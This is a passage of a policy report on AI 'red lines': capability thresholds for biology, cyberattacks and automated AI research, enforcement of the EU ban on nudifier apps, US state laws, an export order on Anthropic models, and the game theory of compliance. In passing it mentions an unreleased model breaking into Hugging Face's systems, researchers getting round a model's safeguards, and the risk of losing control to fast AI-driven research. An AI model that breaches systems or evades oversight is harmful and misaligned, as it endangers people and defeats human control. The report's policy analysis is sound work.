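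Anthropic has come closest to a full test, by measuring how much a model's help improves people's written plans. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so 1.97 may not differ meaningfully from 2, and two laboratories that repeated such a trial could easily get results on opposite sides of that threshold.

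Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and thousands of computer simulations would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, it doubled the overall chance of success, even after allowing for the experts' uncertainty. Its help would have to come at the stages that are hardest because they need materials or practical skill.

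That last condition fits badly with the arithmetic. When the chances of success at several stages multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything else, his overall chance is 0.5%. Perfect planning advice doubles that to 1%, even though the hard stages are no easier. Drafters would have to decide whether they care about the doubling or about the final chance, which is still low.

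In the meantime, a list could put the burden of proof for biology on developers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High level for biology without definitive evidence that it had, and Anthropic provisionally did something similar with Claude Opus 4. An entry could make this a general rule by requiring safeguards for every model above a certain score on tests of biological knowledge until its developer shows that it gives novices little real help. Assessors could apply that rule today because they would only have to agree on a test score, but it would restrict some harmless models.

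### Measuring the speed of AI research

The danger of automated AI research is that AI progress becomes too fast for safety work, defences and laws to keep up. There are no victims to count and no typical attack to simulate, so Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of AI progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

For Anthropic, this means a rate of 82 points a year on the team's index, or about 20 points in three months. The team keeps the comparison period fixed because if it compared each year with the one before, progress could double every year and never reach five times the trend.

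The threshold is easy to calculate but also easy to avoid. Suppose a company's new model scores 21 points higher than the model it released three months earlier. That is a rate of 84 points a year, which crosses the threshold. If the company waits another three months to release the model, the rate falls to 42 points a year, which is below the threshold, even though the company already had the model. The team suggests that auditors may have to examine models before release.

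A fast rate also doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup, since the company may have bought more computers. And by the time the acceleration shows up in a new model, staff can already be using that model to build the next one.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea. The interviewers defined red lines loosely as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments.

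Even supporters expected difficulties. A forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The five-times rule illustrates his point, because it is precise about index scores while the worry is about losing control. A researcher at a leading company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Self-improvement is hard even to define, since programmers have long used software to make other software run faster. Timing was another concern, because a limit could block useful work if it came too early and would be useless if it came too late.

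The study is better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how many researchers see them. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 took part, ten of whom were found through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author identified the themes, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories.

Several sceptics wanted transparency instead, and five participants clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. A shared list can accommodate this by including failure to report as an entry. For example, developers could be required to tell a regulator every month what share of their research is done by AI systems without supervision. Two assessors could easily agree on whether a report had arrived, though checking its accuracy would take more work. Reports would also cover models that are never released to the public. When asked about models that can do AI research, half of the 20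 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### Who can change an entry, and how fast

Within 134 days, Anthropic's models went from no completions of the 32-step attack in 15 attempts to six in ten. An entry that takes years to change could be out of date for most of the time it is in force.

The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing. To change the list, the Commission has to propose a new law, which the European Parliament and the national governments then have to pass.

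The ban on AI-generated intimate images began to apply about eleven months after Grok's editing feature arrived, even though nearly everyone was in a hurry. Negotiators needed more than four of those months to reach a deal. According to the European Union's official text, the regulation dates from 8 July and came into force on 27 July, which left companies about four months to prepare before the ban applied.

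Even that was unusually fast, because lawmakers could add the ban to a package of changes to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, a month before the Grok episode. The original list of prohibited practices first applied in February 2025, almost four years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

The table compares this with some faster procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | Minimum time |
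|---|---|---|
| Adding a prohibited practice to the AI Act | Parliament and national governments, on a proposal from the Commission | No fixed minimum. The 2026 ban took about 11 months |
| Changing certain other parts of the AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Usually 3 months for objections after adoption, or 6 if either asks for more time |
| Adding a drug to the anti-doping list | The World Anti-Doping Agency | 3 months after publication |
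| Placing a new drug under emergency control in the United States | The attorney general | 30 days after a public notice |

The Commission already uses the second procedure for technical details. It can change the amount of training computation above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and it can add uses to the list of high-risk systems. The European Union revised the list of these powers in the 2026 regulation and again left out Article 5. Caution is justified because a prohibition can close a business overnight, and elected politicians should answer for that.

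A shared list could divide the work in a similar way. Legislators would decide what each entry covers, such as attacks on networks without human help. A technical body would set the token budget, the number of attempts and the version of the test. It could change these within three months, for example from 72 attempts to 100, without a vote by legislators.

The American emergency procedure would suit dangers that nobody expected. The attorney general can use it only to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and an order lapses after two years unless it is extended, which can happen once, for a year. A regulator with the same power over AI could have banned undressing tools in early 2026 while lawmakers worked on the permanent text.

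Temporary rules can last much longer than planned. In February 2018, American officials used an emergency order to control all drugs chemically related to fentanyl. Congress extended the controls repeatedly and made them permanent in July 2025. During those years, scientists complained that the controls made it harder to study drugs that might have treated overdoses. An AI entry should therefore lapse unless someone shows that it is still needed. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected thresholds set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and an expiry date limits the damage if he is right.

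### When a minimum becomes a maximum

Critics of a shared list worry that companies will treat the minimum as all they have to do. A developer that now runs 40 safety tests might keep the ten on the list and drop the rest. If its model later helped someone cause harm in an unexpected way, the developer could point out that it had followed every rule.

American car safety law shows that a minimum standard can become a maximum in a particular case, even when lawmakers try to prevent it. Congress wrote into the law that meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability. A woman injured in a 1987 Honda Accord sued because the car had no airbag. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices.

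The cyber threshold could be falsely reassuring in the same way. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a public model that never completes the 32-step attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, almost three quarters of the figure for Mythos Preview. Nearly all of it comes from scams, common malware and ransomware attacks on small firms. The dollar amounts are unreliable, but the team's assumptions imply that a model can stay below the threshold and still cause most of the harm that Mythos Preview would.

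The objection matters most for companies that already do more than the list requires, because a company with no threshold would have to do more to meet even the minimum.

The usual remedy is a catch-all clause, and the best-known example is the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons. An AI version might prohibit developers from releasing a model they have reason to believe will cause harm as serious as the harms covered by the listed entries. Like other catch-all clauses that bind developers of general tools, this one is vague, and it brings back the disagreement over "serious cyberattacks".

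Drafters can reduce this problem by attaching different consequences to specific entries and the catch-all clause. A developer that breaches a specific entry would face a penalty. A developer that finds a comparable danger outside the list would have to report it and delay the release for 30 days while the regulator decided whether to issue a temporary entry. It would face a penalty under the catch-all clause only if it hid the danger or released the model early.

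Suppose a developer's staff find that a new model, which failed all 72 attempts at the simulated attack, can persuade four in ten elderly volunteers to reveal a bank password over the phone. No entry on the list covers this, but the result is in the company's files. Two assessors could agree on whether the developer had reported it, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the model was. A developer could still avoid the duty to report by never running such an experiment, so the list would also have to require some open-ended testing for dangers it does not name.

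## Finding and punishing breaches

A company can safely ignore even a well-written entry if nobody enforces it. Somebody has to notice the breach, an authority needs the legal power to act and enough evidence to prove its case, and the penalty has to reach the people responsible. The European Union's ban on undressing apps is a useful test of these steps, although it has applied only since 2 December 2026.

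### How breaches come to light

| Means | Finding a dangerous capability | Finding a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Good, if every assessor uses the same conditions | Poor, because customers have not used the product yet |
| Outside audit | Good, if the auditor can examine the model itself | Fair, for companies that keep records |
| Incident reports | Late, because something has already gone wrong | Fair, if the company notices the incident and reports it |
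| Whistleblowers | Good for hidden results and skipped tests | Good inside companies, useless for a one-person operation |
| Complaints | Poor, because outsiders rarely know what a model can do | Good, if victims know what happened |
| Monitoring of use | Poor, because most users never ask for anything dangerous | Good for online services, impossible for downloaded models |

Even a good test can come too late if the developer runs it only before a public release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was still unreleased.

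An outside auditor can check whether a developer ran its tests properly if the auditor sees the model and the raw results. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has some of this access. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough. On 29 August 2026 it used its power to demand information for the first time, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked some developers about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and more than 30 others about copyright and training data.

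Complaints are a suitable way to find prohibited practices, but victims can't complain about something they haven't discovered. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph and keeps the result on his phone may never be caught. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from a German think tank, reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such material. Eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For another 22, sites showed the politician's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing app. The brief criticises EU law for relying on victims to find and report such material.

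Developers of online services can search their own logs for breaches instead of waiting for complaints. But when misuse is rare, searching produces many false alarms. For example, a service might have a million users, 100 of whom want help with a crime. If its monitoring software flags 90 of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else, it also flags about 1,000 innocent people. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to the users who want help with a crime, so closing all of them automatically would mostly punish innocent people. If an employee spends 15 minutes on each account, checking them all takes about 270 hours. A large developer has enough staff to do that, but a regulator couldn't do it for every service.

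Whistleblowers can reveal things that logs and tests don't, such as a manager's order to repeat an evaluation until the model passes. People who work with AI developers can report suspected violations securely to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on another developer's model also have a reporting channel. They may notice a problem before a regulator does, though they might hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

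### Who enforces Article 5

Three kinds of authority enforce the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act. The AI Office handles systems made by the same company as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities handle the rest.

The AI Office is responsible for Grok because the company behind it also trained the model and the chatbot is part of X. National regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban against sites that exist only to undress people, because these sites usually run on a model that somebody else developed.

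Each EU country must appoint a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale. It can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Individuals and organisations can complain to the relevant authority or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times (2026). Going to court matters most in a country without a regulator, but a victim who does so may have to pay for a lawyer and identify the operator herself.

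The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is *lower*, as William Fry points out. The table applies these rules to four invented companies.

| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small undressing site | €2 million | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized software firm | €40 million | €2.8 million |
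| Larger software firm | €300 million | €35 million |
| Global platform | €10 billion | €700 million |

The rule for small companies protects start-ups from ruinous fines, but it also covers companies whose whole business is illegal. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated that undressing sites together might earn up to $36 million a year. Even if one company earned all of that and still counted as medium-sized, its maximum fine would be only about $2.5 million. An order to leave the market would matter much more to such companies than the fine.

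No authority appears to have imposed a fine under Article 5 of the EU AI Act by early December 2026. The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but for the first 18 months the authorities had no working enforcement system. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates it to 2 August 2025, probably because the Act's penalty provisions applied from then.

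When the Commission asked national governments in 2025 whether the list needed changing, they repeatedly replied that they had no practical experience with it. The lack of fines therefore doesn't show that companies are complying or that the prohibitions have failed.

Punishing some breaches would also require an authority to act against its own government. In 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to monitor Pride events. Legal experts said the AI Act prohibits this, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. A Hungarian regulator would have had to challenge a law that the country's parliament had just passed. The Act also lets each country decide how far it can fine its public bodies. The Commission can sue a member state in the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases usually take years.

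### The first days of the undressing-app ban

Governments were supposed to appoint national regulators by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising a Politico report, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator when the ban began and that eleven other countries had only temporary ones, which leaves 13 with a permanent one. The Commission had sent letters urging governments to meet their obligations.

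Belgium's digital minister supported the ban during the negotiations. Her office expects the country's telecommunications regulator to enforce it, but parliament must first pass a law and has not set a date for the vote, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*.

An appointed regulator may still lack the power to act. In June, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said, "Until national laws are voted, we are not competent to enforce the AI Act" (Soares 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). Her authority could act against an undressing app under data protection law, but not under the AI Act's ban. She named Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries that had passed the necessary laws.

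In Italy, the national cybersecurity agency enforces the ban. Cavalli (2026), in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo*, objects that the prime minister appoints the agency's director and can dismiss him, and that the more experienced data protection authority has only a limited role under the AI Act. That authority had already used data protection law to issue an emergency order against the undressing app Clothoff on 1 October 2025, 14 months before the ban. Data protection law applies because an app can't undress someone in a photograph without processing her personal data.

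*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The finding comes from Indicator, a publication about digital deception, though several news outlets credited it to Agora Digitale Transformation, the think tank behind the study of European politicians.

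The investigation also tested ten sites by uploading a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mainly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirmed that they had consent.

This is strong evidence that the sites still offered undressing, but it doesn't prove that all ten broke the law. The ban protects real, identifiable people, and the person in the test picture was neither. A site's operator could claim that the site would have blocked a picture of a real woman who hadn't consented. That seems unlikely if the site relies on a checkbox to confirm consent, since the software can't detect a lie.

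Inspectors could get better evidence by testing sites with adult volunteers. One volunteer would upload another's photograph and tick the consent box without offering any proof. If the site made the nude, the inspectors would know that it had no reliable consent check. The test would not harm anyone, because the person in the photograph had agreed to it. Mantzarlis recommends a similar test, with legal protection and donated photographs, or alternatively letting regulators see exactly how the sites process uploaded pictures.

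The Commission's first public step was to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they limit the spread of undressing apps, whether they have assessed the risk of encouraging violence against women, and how they stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act.

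The Commission had already asked Apple and Google in October 2025 how they kept children from downloading undressing apps, and it was still asking questions fourteen months later. The Standard's *EU grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube over risks to children* explains that such a request can lead to an investigation or a fine but does not imply that the company broke the law.

One day is too short to judge a ban, and regulators may have opened cases they haven't announced. But these sites were easy to find, they advertised what they did, and the authorities had known the start date since July. A breach of a rule on dangerous capabilities would usually be much harder to detect. 5min.at's *EU verbietet Nacktbild-Apps* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission and national governments, demanding that authorities enforce the ban actively and not only after complaints.

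### Why California punishes broken promises

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and requires reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for a single breach of them is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

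The law sets no common threshold for all models. Two developers might each have a model that can complete a simulated attack on a company's network. One has promised not to release such a model, while the other has promised only to "carefully consider" the test results. If both release their models, the first developer breaks the law and the second probably doesn't. A developer can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

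California chose this approach partly because a stricter proposal had failed. In 2024, the governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. He then sought advice from a group of experts, who stressed transparency and outside verification in their report. Under this approach, lawmakers could require companies to keep their promises without first agreeing on what every company should promise. It also makes cases easier to prove, because a prosecutor can compare a company's published framework with its conduct without having to show that the model was too dangerous.

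New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, started out closer to a common minimum. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It still adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

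Illinois' Senate Bill 315 appears to go further on outside checking by having independent auditors examine whether large developers follow their frameworks. Such audits are weakened by the fact that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. California's plan for an auditor registry addresses this problem. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report their misconduct, which should make it harder for an auditor who approves everything to find new clients after a complaint.

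Audits make it more likely that someone discovers a broken promise, but they don't make a weak promise stronger. If a developer promised to "carefully consider" its tests, an honest auditor may find that it did so and give it a clean report. But states could use the same reporting duties, whistleblower protections and audits to enforce a shared list. Companies already have a duty to follow their own frameworks, so states would mainly have to add a duty to comply with the list.

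### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government has also shown that it can stop a model almost immediately without any published list. On Friday 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it disabled both models for everyone.

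Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the letter came after a day of urgent discussions. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary. Anthropic said the letter did not give details of the security concern. Rasser adds that it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had confirmed the finding.

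The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is doubtful whether the Act and these rules cover someone who types questions into a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the server. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers. The department lifted the ban on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

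The government acted quickly compared with the EU's months of preparation. It could do so because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and was subject to American law. If the danger was real, 18 days without the models may have prevented some harm.

The order was much less useful as a rule for developers to follow. Other developers couldn't tell from it how weak a safeguard had to be before the government would intervene, and it wasn't clear what Anthropic had to fix. The department had also chosen a poor remedy, because a restriction on foreigners doesn't stop an American criminal who knows the same trick.

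The lack of a published test also made other motives hard to rule out. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models. Rasser writes that some people would call the June order retaliation, but his argument doesn't depend on that. According to an Economist editorial republished by Mint, fears of a grudge eased after the government appeared to make OpenAI restrict its GPT-5.6 Sol model as well.

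With a shared list, the Amazon finding could have led to a more orderly process. An independent laboratory would have repeated the attack a set number of times within a few days. If the model failed the test, the regulator could have ordered Anthropic to block that method, and shut the model down only if that didn't work. Anthropic could have appealed, and every other developer could have run the same test on its own models. Rasser proposes an agency with specific legal powers for such emergencies. The Economist's editorial suggests that industry bodies could do the technical work under government supervision, as in finance and electricity, while elected leaders decide how much risk to accept.

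### How a ban reaches deployers

A regulator can't inspect every clinic, school and advertising agency that uses AI. Prohibitions reach most deployers through the companies they buy from and sell to.

A hospital might buy a tool for writing medical notes from a software firm that built it on a large developer's model. The developer's acceptable use policy forbids certain uses, and the software firm must include those limits in its contract with the hospital. The hospital then writes them into its rules for staff. If a nurse uses the tool to make a nude image of a patient, the hospital can dismiss the nurse, the software firm can suspend the hospital, and the developer can cut off the software firm.

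Each of these organisations sees only part of what happened. The developer may see the request without knowing which hospital it came from, while the hospital knows the nurse but may never look at her requests. A contract should therefore prohibit breaches and also require each company to pass on any it suspects. William Fry advises businesses that use other companies' generative tools to get suppliers to confirm the tools' safeguards, check the warranties in their contracts, and update their internal policies.

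Large customers can also impose rules through what they buy, as medical boards could by telling doctors which tools to use. A supplier that has to comply with a shared list would then need the same promise from the developer of its AI. The US Department of War showed how far this pressure can reach when it announced in 2026 that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. But the government was pressuring a developer that wanted *more* limits, so buyers can spread weak standards this way as easily as strong ones.

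For consumer apps, the important companies are those that help customers find, pay for or run a product. Mantzarlis found that many undressing sites depend on well-known companies, including Cloudflare and Google. Indicator also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

Search engines illustrate what such a company can and can't do. El Español's *Los expertos alertan* (2026) reports a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, of 181 undressing sites that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month. About a quarter of the traffic came from Google and Bing. If both removed every site from their results, they could cut off that traffic, and would probably deter new users most. But more than half of the traffic came from people who went directly to the sites.

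Search engines are also slow to remove sites that have already closed. Authorities seized CFAKE, a site that hosted sexual deepfakes, in June 2026. In late September, searches for the names of ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from it.

Payment firms may have more influence, because a site that can't take cards loses even customers who already know its address. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of illegal videos, and the site removed millions of videos from unverified users within days. An undressing site could switch to cryptocurrency, but a teenager with a bank card is less likely to pay that way. A payment ban alone would not stop every image, since six sites gave Indicator a free result.

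European law gives most of these companies few duties to look for undressing apps themselves. Shultz and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess such risks, while smaller services mainly respond to reports. The brief recommends that app stores, payment firms, hosting companies and domain registrars should have to check whom they serve. It suggests copying the British offence of failing to prevent a crime. Under Britain's bribery law, for example, a company is liable for a bribe paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

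Such duties are reasonable for obvious cases, such as a site called "Undress Anyone". They are riskier for general tools, since a payment firm can't judge whether an image generator's filters are good enough and may drop every adult business to be safe. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a list of sites it has found in breach, so that payment firms and app stores could act on an official decision rather than guess.

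### Operators abroad and open weights

A foreign operator can ignore a fine. European data protection law already requires many companies outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but authorities can rarely enforce this requirement, according to Shultz and colleagues. The operator of an undressing site may lose nothing by ignoring a regulator's letter if the site has no office, staff or bank account in Europe.

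Authorities can still try to block the site. Italy's communications regulator did this to Escort Advisor, run by a company in Switzerland, because the site didn't check visitors' ages. The company argued that it complied with Swiss law. After the company failed to comply with a June 2026 warning, the regulator ordered Italian internet providers to stop directing users to the site. Punto Informatico's *Tutela dei minori* calls this kind of block practically useless, because users can get round it by using a different service to look up web addresses.

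That judgement is too harsh for undressing apps. Someone determined will get round the block, but a bored 14-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up when the page doesn't load. Blocking would be much less useful against a terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon, who would probably make the extra effort.

Legal action can also close foreign sites or push them out of a market. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites, some of them abroad, under consumer protection and other laws. By the following summer, ten of them had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. But operators can return under new names, and an order in one market doesn't stop them from operating in others. Only about one in six of the October visits to the ten sites that Indicator studied came from the EU, so even a perfectly enforced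 EU ban would leave most of their business intact.

Open weights make enforcement harder because there may be no operator to find. At least two of the ten sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, Alibaba has no accounts to close, and a regulator's order to the company could change only its next model.

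Authorities can still act against anyone who offers a downloaded model to the public through a website, because the site needs a domain name, a hosting company and usually a way to take payments, as a site using a closed model does. They can also ask websites that distribute models to remove versions altered to undress women in photos. They can do very little about a man who runs such a model on his own computer until he shares a picture and someone reports him to the police.

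A regulator would therefore need to test an open-weight model before release, and be able to forbid publication if it fails, to enforce an entry on a dangerous capability against its developer. An American regulator could do that to an American developer but not to a Chinese one. The Economist's editorial estimates that the best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, and most of them have open weights. By its estimate, restricting a model like Mythos delays wide access to similar abilities by a year at most, though suppliers could use that time to fix flaws in their software.

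## How competition affects adoption and compliance

Following a shared list costs money. A company may have to turn customers away, delay a model or pay for tests, and a rival that does none of this can undercut it. DNA suppliers outside the industry's consortium, for example, can undercut members by not reviewing orders. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to train a better model, or could charge less. Companies will join a list and comply with it only if they expect to gain more than they lose to rivals that don't.

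### Two games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In this example, two companies must each decide whether to comply with an entry on a list or defect (break it). The points in the table stand for profit.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 each | 3 each |
| One defects alone | 4 for the defector, 0 for its rival | 2 for the defector, 0 for its rival |
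| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival complies earns 3 points by complying and 4 by defecting. If the rival defects, the company earns 0 by complying and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns one more point either way, so both companies defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had complied.

A penalty of more than one point for defecting makes compliance each company's best choice whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. With a penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival complies earns 3 by complying and 2.5 by defecting. If the rival defects, the company earns 0 by complying and −0.5 by defecting.

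The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Here a company that defects while the other complies earns 2, less than the 3 it would get by complying. Each company therefore does better to comply if it expects the other to comply, and to defect if it expects the other to defect. Both outcomes are stable, and the companies' expectations determine which one they reach.

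If x is the chance that the rival complies, complying earns 3x on average, and defecting earns 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. Complying is therefore better when x is more than one half. A published list might be enough to raise x above one half, because each company can see exactly what the others have promised to do.

Compliance is harder to sustain when there are more companies. Suppose there are five, and a single defector is enough to spoil the result for those that comply. If a company thinks each of its four rivals has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so it complies. If it thinks each has an 80% chance, the figure falls to 41%, and it defects even though it thinks each rival will probably comply.

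Companies can sometimes escape the prisoner's dilemma without a regulator because they compete again with every new model. Suppose each complies until the other defects, and then both defect for good. A company that defects gains one point now and loses two in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth d points today, complying pays when

2d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1

which means that d has to be at least one third. If a breach takes two rounds to come to light, d has to be at least 0.58. Secrecy therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, and so does a belief that one release could decide the whole race, since a company that thinks it can win outright has little reason to care about later rounds.

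### Which entries are tempting to break

The table sorts some possible entries by what a company would gain from breaking them alone.

| Entry | Gain from breaking it alone | Nearest game |
|---|---|---|
| No help with nerve agents for the public | Very little, and one attack could ruin the company | Stag hunt |
| Warn other developers about accounts closed for trying to make weapons | Some saved staff time | Stag hunt |
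| No public release of a model that can attack company networks alone | Sales to programmers and security firms | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No AI research by AI systems without human supervision | A better model sooner | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No undressing of real people by a general chatbot | Some attention and subscriptions, at the risk of a scandal | Either |
| No websites made for undressing people | The site's whole income | Neither |

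Even a ban on helping people make nerve agents can lose a company some users. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some questions from chemistry students, who may switch to a chatbot with looser filters. A company can accept that loss more easily if its rivals' filters are equally strict.

The owner of a site that uses AI to undress people in photos would have to close it to comply, so he would ignore the ban whatever his competitors did. Publishing a list can't persuade him. To deter him, a penalty has to cost him more than the business is worth.

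An entry can also move from one game to the other. If customers start to ask for proof that a model passed an independent test, the payoff for being the only company to skip the test might fall from 4 to 2. Regulators can cause this shift without fines by making test results public and buying only from companies whose models pass.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters companies less when they think they are unlikely to be caught. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act for a prohibited practice is 7% of turnover, or $4.2 billion. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $420 million, so it would still expect to gain from a banned feature that brings in $1 billion of profit.

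If each point in the prisoner's dilemma is worth $1 billion, the expected fine is 0.42 points, but it would take one point to make the feature unprofitable. At the same maximum fine, regulators would have to catch about 24% of breaches to reach that level. The deterrent may be weaker still, because authorities seldom impose the maximum. With the same 10% chance of being caught, California's maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of $100,000.

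Losing access to a market can matter more than the fine. Suppose the company makes $12 billion of its sales in the EU, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator takes its whole chatbot off the market there for a year. That adds an expected loss of $1.2 billion in sales. If half of that would have been profit, the total expected loss, including the fine, is $1.02 billion, just enough to make the $1 billion feature a bad investment. An order to remove only the banned feature would add much less, since the company would keep its past earnings from the feature and could still sell everything else.

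The 10% chance of being caught is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the entry. A company that openly sells an undressing tool is almost certain to be caught, so its expected fine is close to the full $4.2 billion. For a company that skips a safety test on a model only its own staff use, the chance of being caught could be far below 10%. Fines alone are therefore a poor way to enforce entries that companies can break in private.

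### What companies promise if their rivals do less

The leading developers' own policies account for this problem. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and the lack of safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

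The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was less specific. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy once had a similar footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

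These clauses are reasonable for a company in a stag hunt, since its safeguards achieve less when a criminal can use another company's model. OpenAI's condition of staying more protective also limits the damage. If two companies had that condition, neither could become less protective than the other, though both could lower their safeguards most of the way to the level of a third company without it. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short, and it may have little information and a commercial reason to assume the worst.

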